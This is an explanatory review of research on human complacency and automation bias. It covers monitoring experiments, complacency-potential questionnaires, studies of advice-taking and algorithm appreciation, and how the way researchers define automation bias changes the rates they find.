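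Their explanation overlaps with the attentional one, because a less thorough search is a loss of attention, whether it comes from carelessness or from a sensible belief that an unmarked image is probably clear. But the shared mechanism does not cover a higher standard of evidence, just as it does not cover discounting. The fall from 46% to 21% could come from either a less thorough search or a higher standard of evidence. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know whether the specialists noticed the cancers and judged them harmless, or never noticed them.

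The answer affects which remedy would work. A hospital might require specialists to record a provisional decision before seeing the computer's marks, so that they cannot skip the search. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this would not help if the cause were instead a higher standard of evidence, and that the extra paperwork could add to time pressure and make the search worse.

### What one simulation can settle

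Only one student in 11 showed discounting in the AutoCAMS experiments. In that simulation, the right readings show conclusively whether the aid is correct, so a student who notices them has little reason to believe it when it is wrong. A specialist looking at a faint shadow on an X-ray has no equivalent reading to establish whether she or the aid is right. Discounting and shifts in the standard of evidence can therefore affect her judgment much more, and could account for a far larger share of the errors.

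A flight simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) suggests the same caution. Pilots used aids that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft, and some aids also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots often followed it even though they could feel aircraft movements that were inconsistent with it. They could feel these movements without having to open or look at anything, so not looking cannot explain the errors. They must have either failed to register what they felt or given it too little weight.

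The sample is also very small. Of the five students in the second experiment who had opened everything, four could not recall it correctly, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The error rate at a first failure varied from 21% to 75% across experiments with the same simulation. Differences in training may account for some of this variation, but nobody has fully explained it.

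The participants were mostly students who had practised for hours, not operators with years of experience. The results are still relevant, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices. But the balance between the routes is uncertain for experienced operators. They may need fewer readings to spot a contradiction, but may also have better reasons to think that a gauge has failed.

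The experiment itself may partly explain why some students appeared to look at readings without processing them. The experimenters told students to check every diagnosis, and a click was enough to comply. Some may have opened the readings as a formality and hardly glanced at them. The log recorded only clicks, so eye tracking might show that some of these students weren't looking. The same could happen in a workplace that requires people to tick a box for each reading. Such a rule would produce complete records without necessarily preventing errors, which may be why Skitka's instruction to verify every directive had so little effect.

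A more direct test of a shared mechanism would expose the same people to both kinds of failure, a missed alert during monitoring and wrong advice during a decision, and record their eye movements in each task. If the people who look least in one task also look least in the other, and this explains their errors, one mechanism would be the simpler explanation. If people can neglect an autopilot yet carefully check every diagnosis, complacency and automation bias would need separate explanations, even though both involve attention.

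## Are some people more complacent than others?

In the AutoCAMS experiments, some students followed a wrong diagnosis that others with the same training and aid caught. Those who followed it may have been generally inclined to rely on machines, or they may have had a momentary lapse. If complacency depends partly on the person, an employer could in principle test for it in advance. Researchers have been trying to measure it with questionnaires since the early 1990s.

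### Trait, attitude, tendency or behaviour

The word "complacent" can refer to a trait, an attitude, a tendency towards one system, or behaviour. A trait lasts for years and shows with any machine. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view that a person has learned and might revise, such as a belief that computers make fewer mistakes than clerks. A tendency towards one system is narrower. For example, a nurse may have stopped checking an infusion pump that has run well for three years but still check every setting on the new one beside it. Behaviour is what a person does, such as how often the nurse looked at the old pump last night.

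A questionnaire can measure an attitude fairly directly. To establish a trait, researchers need measurements taken far apart in time and with different machines. To establish a tendency towards one system, they have to watch someone use it for a while. To call behaviour complacent, they also need a standard for how the person should have behaved.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, treated complacency potential as an attitude. They proposed that overconfidence in automation may lead to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, such as high workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. They also thought that people acquire the attitude through experience. For example, a pilot may skip some items on the takeoff checklist for years without trouble. This affects his performance only when an item he skipped has failed and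 he is, say, unusually busy.

Later researchers often treated complacency potential as a personality trait. The 1993 paper allowed this interpretation because it defined an attitude as a "personal disposition" that people have to different degrees.

### A questionnaire about cash machines

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 statements for their Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, drawing on incident reports, existing questionnaires about computers, and discussions with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports chose 20 of the statements. Four of the 20 were fillers, included to check that people were answering conscientiously. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so the total for the other 16 can range from 16 to 80. The first 139 people to complete the scale, all students, averaged about 58.

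One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others are about computer-aided surgery, library card catalogues, and trusting a video recorder's timer to tape a programme needed for class. None of the 12 items listed in the paper is about how often a person checks anything. Agreeing that automatic landing systems have made flying safer raises the score, but a well-informed person who doesn't tend to neglect her instruments might also agree.

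The students' answers were fairly stable. Forty-four of them returned a second copy by post three months later, and their two scores correlated at 0.87. This may be one reason to think of complacency potential as a trait, but a person's opinion of cash machines can easily last three months and then change after a bad experience with one.

Singh and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people answer in similar ways. One group was about automation in general. They named the other four confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and proposed that these were components of complacency. Within each of the four, answers agreed closely, with values of Cronbach's alpha between 0.82 and 0.95. (Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.)

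When Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave the 12 listed items to 475 people in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, neither these four groups nor a single overall score fitted the answers well. Alpha was 0.71 for confidence but only 0.34 to 0.39 for the other three groups. The four items they could not obtain do not explain the low alphas, because none of them belongs to these groups. The original sample may have been too small to group the items reliably, and some of the questions were out of date by 2019, such as one about choosing between a computer and a card catalogue.

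### Twelve high scorers

The best-known evidence that the scale predicts behaviour comes from *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), by the same three researchers. Twenty-four non-pilots did the same three flight tasks as in that year's main complacency experiment. The researchers split them at the median complacency potential score. Among the high scorers, people with higher scores tended to detect a smaller share of the automation failures (a correlation of -0.42).

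If the split put 12 people in each half, the correlation of -0.42 is very weak evidence. It is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.80 to 0.20, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about one time in six.

The median split is a further problem. If complacency potential makes people miss failures, there is no obvious reason why it should help predict detection only above the median. The split also gives researchers three chances to find a relationship, because they can test the high scorers, the low scorers or everyone together.

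In the same study, extraversion was unrelated to detection, but people who reported feeling energetic detected more failures at first when the automation's reliability was constant. The researchers called detection's relationships with complacency potential and energy "modest", which describes their size fairly but understates the uncertainty.

### Boredom, absentmindedness and self-confidence

According to Prinzel's *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (2002), pilots who report incidents to NASA often describe having been bored, preoccupied or inattentive, frequently without being tired. These reports gave Lawrence Prinzel and his colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center reason to test boredom proneness and absentmindedness alongside complacency potential. They again found a link between complacency potential and poorer monitoring.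 DeVries, one of these colleagues, concluded in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001) that "personality predispositions" influence who succumbs to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gave personality less weight.

Even a strong link with boredom or absentmindedness would be hard to interpret, because an absent-minded person may also miss an abnormal gauge when running everything by hand. To show that absentmindedness makes people complacent about automation, researchers would have to find that automation worsens absent-minded people's ability to detect problems more than it worsens other people's.

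Prinzel also studied self-efficacy, a person's belief in her ability to do a particular task. The experiment in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) had 30 participants, most of them learning to fly. Prinzel split them at the median by their confidence in doing a monitoring task. The two groups had performed that task equally well, so they differed in confidence but not measurably in skill. Both groups then did the three flight tasks. The automation either caught 14 of every 16 engine malfunctions throughout or alternated between catching 14 and catching 9.

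Less confident people whose automation stayed constant were worse at detecting its failures than everyone else, including less confident people whose automation varied. Their complacency, if that is the right name for it, therefore depended on the automation as well as on their confidence.

Participants could also hand the steering over to the automation when the work became harder. In the less confident group, 87% did so. Nobody in the confident group did, and that group found the hard sessions more demanding. Prinzel called self-efficacy a "double-edged sword" for this reason. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, confidence seems to have protected people from misuse but encouraged disuse. This result fits Patton's later finding about trust and self-confidence.

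The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. If Prinzel's main statistic is right, the two groups' detection scores hardly overlapped, which would be extraordinary for groups that differed on a confidence questionnaire. This kind of self-efficacy is also specific to a task rather than a personality trait, since a pilot may be confident in her steering but not in her radio work.

### A scale about monitoring

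Merritt and colleagues thought the 1993 scale was out of date because most researchers by 2019 described complacency in terms of attention, while the old items were mainly about whether machines are trustworthy. They wrote ten new items. In many of these, they asked people to imagine being busy, because people with nothing else to do would probably all claim they would monitor a system often. They also avoided naming particular devices so that the items would not date as quickly.

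The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 475. They found that the ten items formed two groups of five in one random half of the sample, and confirmed the grouping in the other half.

| | Alleviating workload | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Willingness to use automation when busy | Belief that automation needs little watching |
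| Sample item | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" |
| Alpha | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with the 1993 scale | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with a general tendency to trust machines | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The two groups correlated at only 0.14, so Merritt and colleagues recommend treating them as separate scales. Someone can like handing tasks to a machine and still intend to check its work. The 1993 scale seems to belong with the first group, which suggests it measures how much people like using automation more than how they supervise it.

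Two of the monitoring items also show a gap between what people think they should do and what they expect to do. On average, respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an aid's performance (about 4.0 out of 5), but they were less sure that they would watch carefully for errors when busy (about 3.25).

To test whether the scores predicted complacency, Merritt and colleagues asked people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. The monitoring items predicted the answers reliably, but the 1993 scale and the workload items did not.

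| | 1993 result | 2019 result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Attitudes to everyday devices | Attitudes to monitoring |
| Outcome | Failures detected in a flight simulation | Monitoring that people expected to do in imagined situations |
| People | The high scorers among 24 | 475 |
| What -0.42 is | A correlation | A regression coefficient; the simple correlation is -0.38 |
| What the minus sign means | Higher scorers detected fewer failures | Higher scorers expected to monitor less |

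A negative coefficient here means that people who considered monitoring less necessary expected to do less of it, because the scale for the imagined situations runs from 1 (never monitor) to 5 (constantly). One sentence in the paper's results gives the opposite interpretation, that higher scorers were less complacent, but the interpretation in the discussion is correct.

The 2019 correlation of -0.38, from 475 people, is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets of questions behind it are nearly the same. In the same survey, people answered questions about whether automation is worth watching when they are busy and whether they would watch it then. The correlation therefore shows mainly that their answers were roughly consistent. Merritt and colleagues accept that people may behave differently when a real failure could hurt someone, and they recommend tests that use eye tracking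 or measure how long people take to notice a failure.

They also point out that nobody had tested the assumption that complacency potential extends across technologies. Researchers could test it by asking the same people about several systems, such as a car, a thermostat and an AI assistant. If the answers varied mostly from person to person, that would support a general tendency. If a typical person's answers varied as much between systems as answers varied between people, a single score for each person would hide large differences in how they treat each system.

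The monitoring items have no benchmark either. A respondent who thinks of her thermostat may be right that it needs little attention. If so, she is not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, but she will score higher than someone who watches a thermostat constantly.

### What can an employer do with a score?

A high score on the 1993 scale is evidence that someone thinks well of a set of mostly old devices, while a high score on the monitoring items is evidence that they see little need to watch automation when they are busy. Researchers can use these scores to compare groups, or to check that the people most enthusiastic about automation are not all in one group of an experiment. An instructor might use the monitoring items to start a discussion about which systems need watching.

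These scores would need to predict individual behaviour much more accurately to be a sound basis for choosing staff. Suppose, generously, that they correlated at -0.42 with how much people monitor at work, and that both followed a bell curve. If an employer rejected the half of applicants with the highest scores, about 64 of every 100 people rejected would monitor less than the typical applicant, but the other 36 would monitor more. Rejecting people at random would give 50 and 50. The scores would probably do worse in practice, because applicants for a control room job can guess how the employer wants them to answer a question about whether monitoring is a waste of time.

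An employer would probably gain more by changing the work than by selecting people for their attitudes. In the 1993 complacency experiments, people who had not been selected for their attitudes detected far more failures when the automation's reliability varied or when they had no other tasks.

A score is even less useful for assigning blame after an accident. Many operators who score above the median have never missed a failure. If a pilot fills in the questionnaire after the accident, it may already have changed his opinion of automation, and answers he gave years earlier are not evidence of where he was looking on the day. Prinzel spent years studying differences between people but still described complacency as "a natural result" of automation, because operators understandably come to trust machines that usually work.

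## How does automation bias differ from taking advice, preferring algorithms and obeying authority?

People follow wrong advice from colleagues and wrong orders from managers, as well as wrong recommendations from machines. An error that looks like automation bias may therefore have a more general cause, and might also have happened if a person had made the recommendation.

### Taking advice

In the usual experiment on advice-taking, a person makes a numerical estimate, sees someone else's estimate of the same thing, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far she moves towards the advice:

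Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then learns that someone else guessed 163 and changes her answer to 149. Her weight of advice is (149 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

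Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, report that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, when 0.5 would be rational. The case for 0.5 is that two equally accurate people with unrelated errors will partly cancel out each other's mistakes if they average their guesses. If one is more accurate than the other, the best weight is:

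w = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₐ²)

Here σₛ² is the variance of the person's own errors and σₐ² is the variance of the adviser's. The best weight is 0.8 if the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the person's, and 0.2 if they are typically twice the size.

Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. By the formula, 0.32 is too much for an adviser whose errors are twice as large as one's own, and 0.48 is too little for one whose errors are half as large. So people can give too much weight to bad advice even if they give too little to advice in general.

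People keep discounting advice even when they have better information. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment they also knew how their own record compared with the adviser's. They still trusted themselves more than the records justified.

In advice-taking experiments, people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may help explain why these results seem to conflict with a bias towards machines. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations for discounting: people stay close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Both explanations assume that the person already has a view, but someone who uses a decision aid often sees its recommendation before forming one.

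The choices are different too. A person guessing a weight can move 30% of the way towards the advice, but a pilot deciding which engine to shut down has to pick one.

Weight of advice also does not measure how people use other evidence. Someone may arrive at 0.3 by studying the photograph again, or by moving her answer slightly without another look. Automation bias, in Mosier and Skitka's sense, depends on whether the advice replaced looking at other information, so the weight of advice alone, whether high or low, is not enough to tell whether it occurred.

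### Preferring algorithms, and avoiding them

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the same method to test whether people listen more to machines than to people. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

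| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how one stranger would rate another as a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 other researchers predicted the result of the dating experiment, on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

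Algorithm appreciation in these experiments was not overreliance. Advice that averages hundreds of guesses should usually get much more than half the weight, and even 0.45 is less than half. Participants underused the advice whatever its label, but those who thought it came from an algorithm underused it less.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

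Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had reported an apparently opposite result. In one of their tasks, people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own estimates or a statistical model's. Before choosing, they saw how well the model had performed, how well people had performed, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than they were. They were more tolerant of human mistakes than of the model's.

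As Logg and colleagues point out, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than themselves. The experiments therefore show that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but they offer little evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. This kind of aversion depends on feedback that reveals the algorithm's errors.

Later reviews found preferences both for AI and for humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the task needed a personal touch. Otherwise, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan lists forecasting a product's sales and judging a painting's period among the tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. In a separate analysis of consumers,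 Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied greatly with the context.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are preferences between sources, but automation bias requires no such preference. In Skitka's written scenario about an aircraft, students favoured neither the computer nor the gauges, yet other students in her flight simulation followed about 65% of the computer's wrong directives. A busy person may prefer a colleague's opinion and still act on the computer's recommendation because it is already on the screen.

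People can also prefer machines without neglecting evidence. A radiologist might think a program is better than any of her colleagues and still examine every image herself. And a preference doesn't always affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But their decisions about how much to give to charity were no different whether they received AI advice, human advice or no advice.

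### Expecting machines to do better

People may follow a machine because they expect it to make fewer mistakes than a person would. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with an aid that the researchers described as either automated or human. They expected the automated aid to perform better. But when they had to decide whose answers to rely on, they tended to favour their own, and they were more likely to reject the automated aid than the human one.

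Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that this happens because people expect automation to be almost perfect. If so, an ordinary number of errors from a machine will seem worse than the same number from a person. High expectations could therefore lead people to rely on a machine too much before they notice its first error and too little afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists belief in the system's superior judgement among the reasons people follow wrong automated advice. If that is right, people who expect more of an aid should follow more of its wrong advice. But people don't need high expectations to follow wrong advice, because Skitka's participants underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives.

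### Obeying authority

"Authority" can refer to expertise, as when a cardiologist is an authority on hearts, or to position, as when a manager has authority over staff. The two are easy to confuse here. Someone who expects a machine to be accurate treats it as an expert, whereas obedience normally involves authority that comes from position.

The best-known experiments on obedience are Stanley Milgram's, which he first reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When participants hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on, and eventually told them they had no other choice. Of 40 men, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling or protesting.

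Obedience differs from automation bias because people can obey even when they notice that something is wrong, as the men who protested in Milgram's experiment did. A pilot with automation bias sees no conflict, because the computer's message has shaped what he thinks is wrong with the engine. Removing the person in charge should therefore reduce obedience but not automation bias. When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end, whereas the pilot would presumably shut down the wrong engine even if he were alone.

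The contrast is less sharp if Milgram's participants were doing more than following orders. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher later argued that the participants continued because they identified with the study's scientific purpose. If so, some may have accepted the experimenter's judgement that it was right to go on, which is closer to taking expert advice.

Automated aids can also give commands. Skitka's did, so a student might have pressed a button simply because she was instructed to. Researchers can check for this by asking people what they believed when they acted. Manzey and colleagues did so in their second AutoCAMS experiment and found little sign of obedience, since only one of the 11 students who erred could report the evidence against the diagnosis.

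Obedience is more likely in a workplace where managers expect staff to follow the software. An employee who privately disagrees with a recommendation but carries it out to avoid trouble is obeying her managers. Training her to check the software would not help, because she already knows the recommendation is wrong.

### Sharing the work

People also tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring*, Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues (2007) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system with a second person checked the system less than people who monitored it alone.

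This can remove most of the benefit of having a second person check. Suppose one person working alone catches 90% of failures. Two people who keep up that standard and work independently would together miss only 1 failure in 100. If each catches only 70% because the other is there, they would together miss 9 in 100, barely fewer than the 10 that one person would miss alone.

Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people also do less when their partner is a machine. If so, part of what researchers call automation bias is a general response to shared responsibility, and people should also check less when they hear that a careful colleague has already checked something. Domeinski and colleagues' experiment shows that loafing can make people worse at monitoring automation. It does not show that a machine causes people to loaf, because everyone in it monitored an automated system and the difference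 came from the human partner.

### Changing only the label

An experimenter could test whether a response is specific to automation by giving two groups the same advice and the same access to other evidence, but telling one group that the advice came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. Some of the advice would have to be wrong in ways participants could discover, and ideally the experimenter would record what participants checked. If those who thought the advice came from a machine checked less or followed more of the wrong advice, they would be responding to the fact that the source was a machine. If the stated source made no difference, the errors would come from how people treat advice in general.

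Logg and colleagues changed only the label, but their advice about the man's weight was good and participants could check it only against the photograph. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to the full test. Participants decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile by comparing features such as tail shape with a guide. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

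| Share of answers changed | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, 2025 | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| 702 members of the public of similar age and education, 2022 | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the exact levels are uncertain, but this should not affect the comparison much because participants received the two labels equally often. Among the cadets, the description of testing mattered more. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not.

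Differences of 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points are weak support for the overall bias towards automation that Kahn and colleagues see in their results. The label may still have a small effect, since they report significant differences between conditions in the full public sample of 9,000. They also count how often people switched to wrong advice and call this automation bias, but they count only advice with the AI label. Without the same count for the human analyst, we can't tell whether the errors had anything to do with automation.

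In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, which the researchers labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor".

With the human label and a supporting argument, 75% of those advised to push the stranger judged pushing to be right, compared with 18% of those advised against it, so the advice moved opinion by 57 points. With the ChatGPT label, the figures were 70% and 27%, a difference of 43 points. Without an argument, the advice moved opinion by 59 points under the human label and 54 under the ChatGPT label. Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels, and if anything the human one had slightly more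 influence. However, the dilemma has no agreed answer and participants had no evidence to look up, so the experiment can test whether a label adds influence but not whether it makes people neglect evidence.

The medical evidence is similar. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues used advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, whichever label it had.

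The same paper describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The wrong suggestions clearly did great harm, but no group received the same suggestions from a colleague, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm occurred because they came from a machine.

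The label may have mattered more to Logg's participants than to those in the later studies because Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary people, whereas the others mostly compared a machine with someone who sounded qualified, such as an analyst or a moral adviser. To Logg's participants, "algorithm" may have suggested better advice. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 0.12 to 0.16. In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, describing an adviser as good instead of neutral raised it by 0.11. Studies of financial advice are consistent with this explanation. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI advice higher with an expert's label than with no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that labels mainly affected how knowledgeable the source seemed, while writing style mainly affected opinions of the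 message itself. But these studies measured ratings, and people may rate advice highly without following it.

Machine-written text can influence people even when they do not know that a machine wrote it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions by text message with "an advisor", without revealing whether it was an LLM or another participant. People relied on the LLM's advice 83% of the time and on human advice 65% of the time. The label cannot explain this gap, because both kinds of adviser were called "an advisor". However, some people may have guessed which kind they had, and the human advisers often had to argue against their own answers.

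In another of their experiments, all participants knew that the adviser was an LLM. It persuaded them to adopt a wrong answer in 42% of conversations, but in only 17% of cases when it displayed the answer as a single line. Conversation added much more influence than the machine label had on its own.

These studies give little reason to think that people follow wrong advice mainly because it comes from a machine. Machines could still cause many more unchecked errors than human advisers do, even if people respond to both in the same way. A program can advise on every case, instantly and in the same format, and can build up a record of hundreds of correct answers in a week. People might also stop checking a colleague with that record, but few colleagues could build one so quickly.

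### One wrong diagnosis

Suppose a doctor sees a breathless patient and accepts a diagnostic program's suggestion of pneumonia. The patient actually has heart failure, and a blood test in his record points to it. Each concept explains her mistake differently, and more than one explanation could be true.

| Concept | What it would mean in this case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-taking | She first put the chance of pneumonia at 40%, saw the program's figure of 90% and settled on 65%, a weight of 0.5 | Her estimates before and after she saw the advice |
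| Algorithm appreciation | She gave the diagnosis more weight because a program made it | She gives less weight to the same diagnosis from an equally good colleague |
| Algorithm aversion | It does not explain this mistake, but could make her reject the program's correct diagnoses once she discovers the error | She stops using the program after an error that she would forgive in a colleague |
| Expecting machines to do better | She thought the program was hardly ever wrong | Her estimate of its error rate before she saw the patient |
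| Obedience | She suspected heart failure but recorded pneumonia because the hospital expects doctors to follow the program | Her private opinion differs from the diagnosis she recorded |
| Social loafing | She checked less because she was sharing responsibility for the diagnosis | She checks more when she alone is responsible |
| Automation bias | She let the program's answer replace opening the blood test or weighing its result | A record of what she opened and could recall, and better diagnoses of similar cases without the program |

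## How much does the choice of definition change what a study finds?

Two researchers can watch the same people use the same aid and report very different rates of automation bias, depending on how they define it. Since the 1990s, the term has referred to a mental shortcut, a tendency and an error, but recent official texts and reviews often define it as overreliance.

### How recent texts define automation bias

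EU legislators used the term "automation bias" in Article 14 of the AI Act (2024), which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Automatic reliance differs from over-reliance, since relying on an aid out of habit is not excessive if checking its output would not be worth the time.

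The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes automation bias as trusting AI outputs without enough scrutiny. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define it as over-relying on an automated system. They add that people affected by it monitor less and trust and delegate too much. They also say it usually appears as omission or commission errors.

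Two research reviews also start from overreliance. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) describes people becoming overreliant on decision support and therefore less vigilant in seeking and processing information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, defines automation bias as overreliance in which people favour automated recommendations over their own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts those recommendations.

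| Text | Process, behaviour or error? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Process (relying automatically) or behaviour (relying too much) |
| Bengio and colleagues | Process (too little scrutiny), together with an attitude (trust) |
| Kahn and colleagues, 2024 | Behaviour, with reduced monitoring, excessive trust and errors as its signs |
| Lyell and Coiera | Behaviour that leads to a poorer process |
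| Romeo and Conti | Behaviour, though most of the studies they reviewed measure errors |

Some of these texts also merge automation bias with complacency. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct, but treat them as interchangeable "for simplicity", as earlier reviews did. The 2024 brief uses Tesla crashes to illustrate omission errors caused by automation bias. In one, the driver was watching a film when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The NTSB used the term "automation complacency" for a similar failure in Uber's test car. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* defines complacency, too, as over-relying on automation, so all three terms can now have the same definition.

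Merging the terms can create disagreements. Lyell and Coiera counted complacency studies as studies of automation bias and concluded that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, "contrary to the prevailing human factors view". But the single tasks in which they found it typically involved diagnosis, not monitoring. The prevailing view fits monitoring experiments such as the one in 1993, in which people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the failures. If complacency and automation bias are separate, both findings can be right. People may miss a machine's failures only when they have other work to do, but may follow its wrong advice even when they don't.

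### One set of answers, four results

Suppose doctors look for fractures in X-ray images with an aid that answers yes or no. The aid is wrong on 20 images. Reading alone, the doctors make the same mistake as the aid on 8 of these and are right on the other 12. After seeing the aid's answers, they are wrong on 13, the same 8 plus 5 that they had got right alone. According to a log, they accepted 9 of the 13 wrong answers without checking them.

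| What the researcher counts as automation bias | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with wrong advice | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Accepting wrong advice unchecked | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Switching from a right answer to the aid's wrong one | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Making more errors than without the aid | 13 of 20, minus 8 of 20 | 25 percentage points |

Agreement with wrong advice was the most common measure in Romeo and Conti's review. That measure attributes all 13 errors to the aid, although the doctors would have made 8 of them alone. Counting only switches from a right answer to a wrong one excludes those 8, but this may understate the aid's effect, since a doctor who took a second look without it might have corrected some of them.

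The excess over unaided errors measures the aid's net effect, so corrected mistakes can offset new ones. If the doctors had corrected 2 of their 8 original mistakes and switched to the wrong answer on 7 other images, they would still have made 13 errors, an excess of 25 points, but the switching rate would be 7 of 12, or 58%.

The process measure gives nearly the same result as switching here, but the two may describe different cases. Between 4 and 8 of the 9 unchecked answers are ones the doctors also got wrong without the aid. So the doctors didn't check in at least 1, and possibly all, of the 5 cases where they abandoned a right answer. A full process measure would also include images on which the aid was right.

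The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose less experienced doctors are wrong on 12 of the 20 images alone and on 15 with the aid, and that the 15 include all 12 original mistakes. They agree with wrong advice 75% of the time, which is more often than the first group, but they switch from a correct answer slightly less often (3 of 8, or 38%) and have a smaller excess (15 points). They are therefore more prone to automation bias by the first measure but less prone by the other two.

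This affects how to interpret the claim that expertise protects people. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 210 nurses and physicians by Kücking and colleagues. Participants who assessed wounds better at the start were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. But better assessors would agree less with false recommendations even if the AI influenced nobody. Expertise may still protect people, but we can't establish that from this measure alone.

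Process and outcome measures can also give different results in real data. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions, measures automation bias by how intensively people verify an AI system's recommendations. According to Romeo and Conti, people verified less when a dashboard combined the AI's ratings into a single score, but their decisions were no worse. The single score therefore increased automation bias if the term means checking less, but not if it means making more errors.

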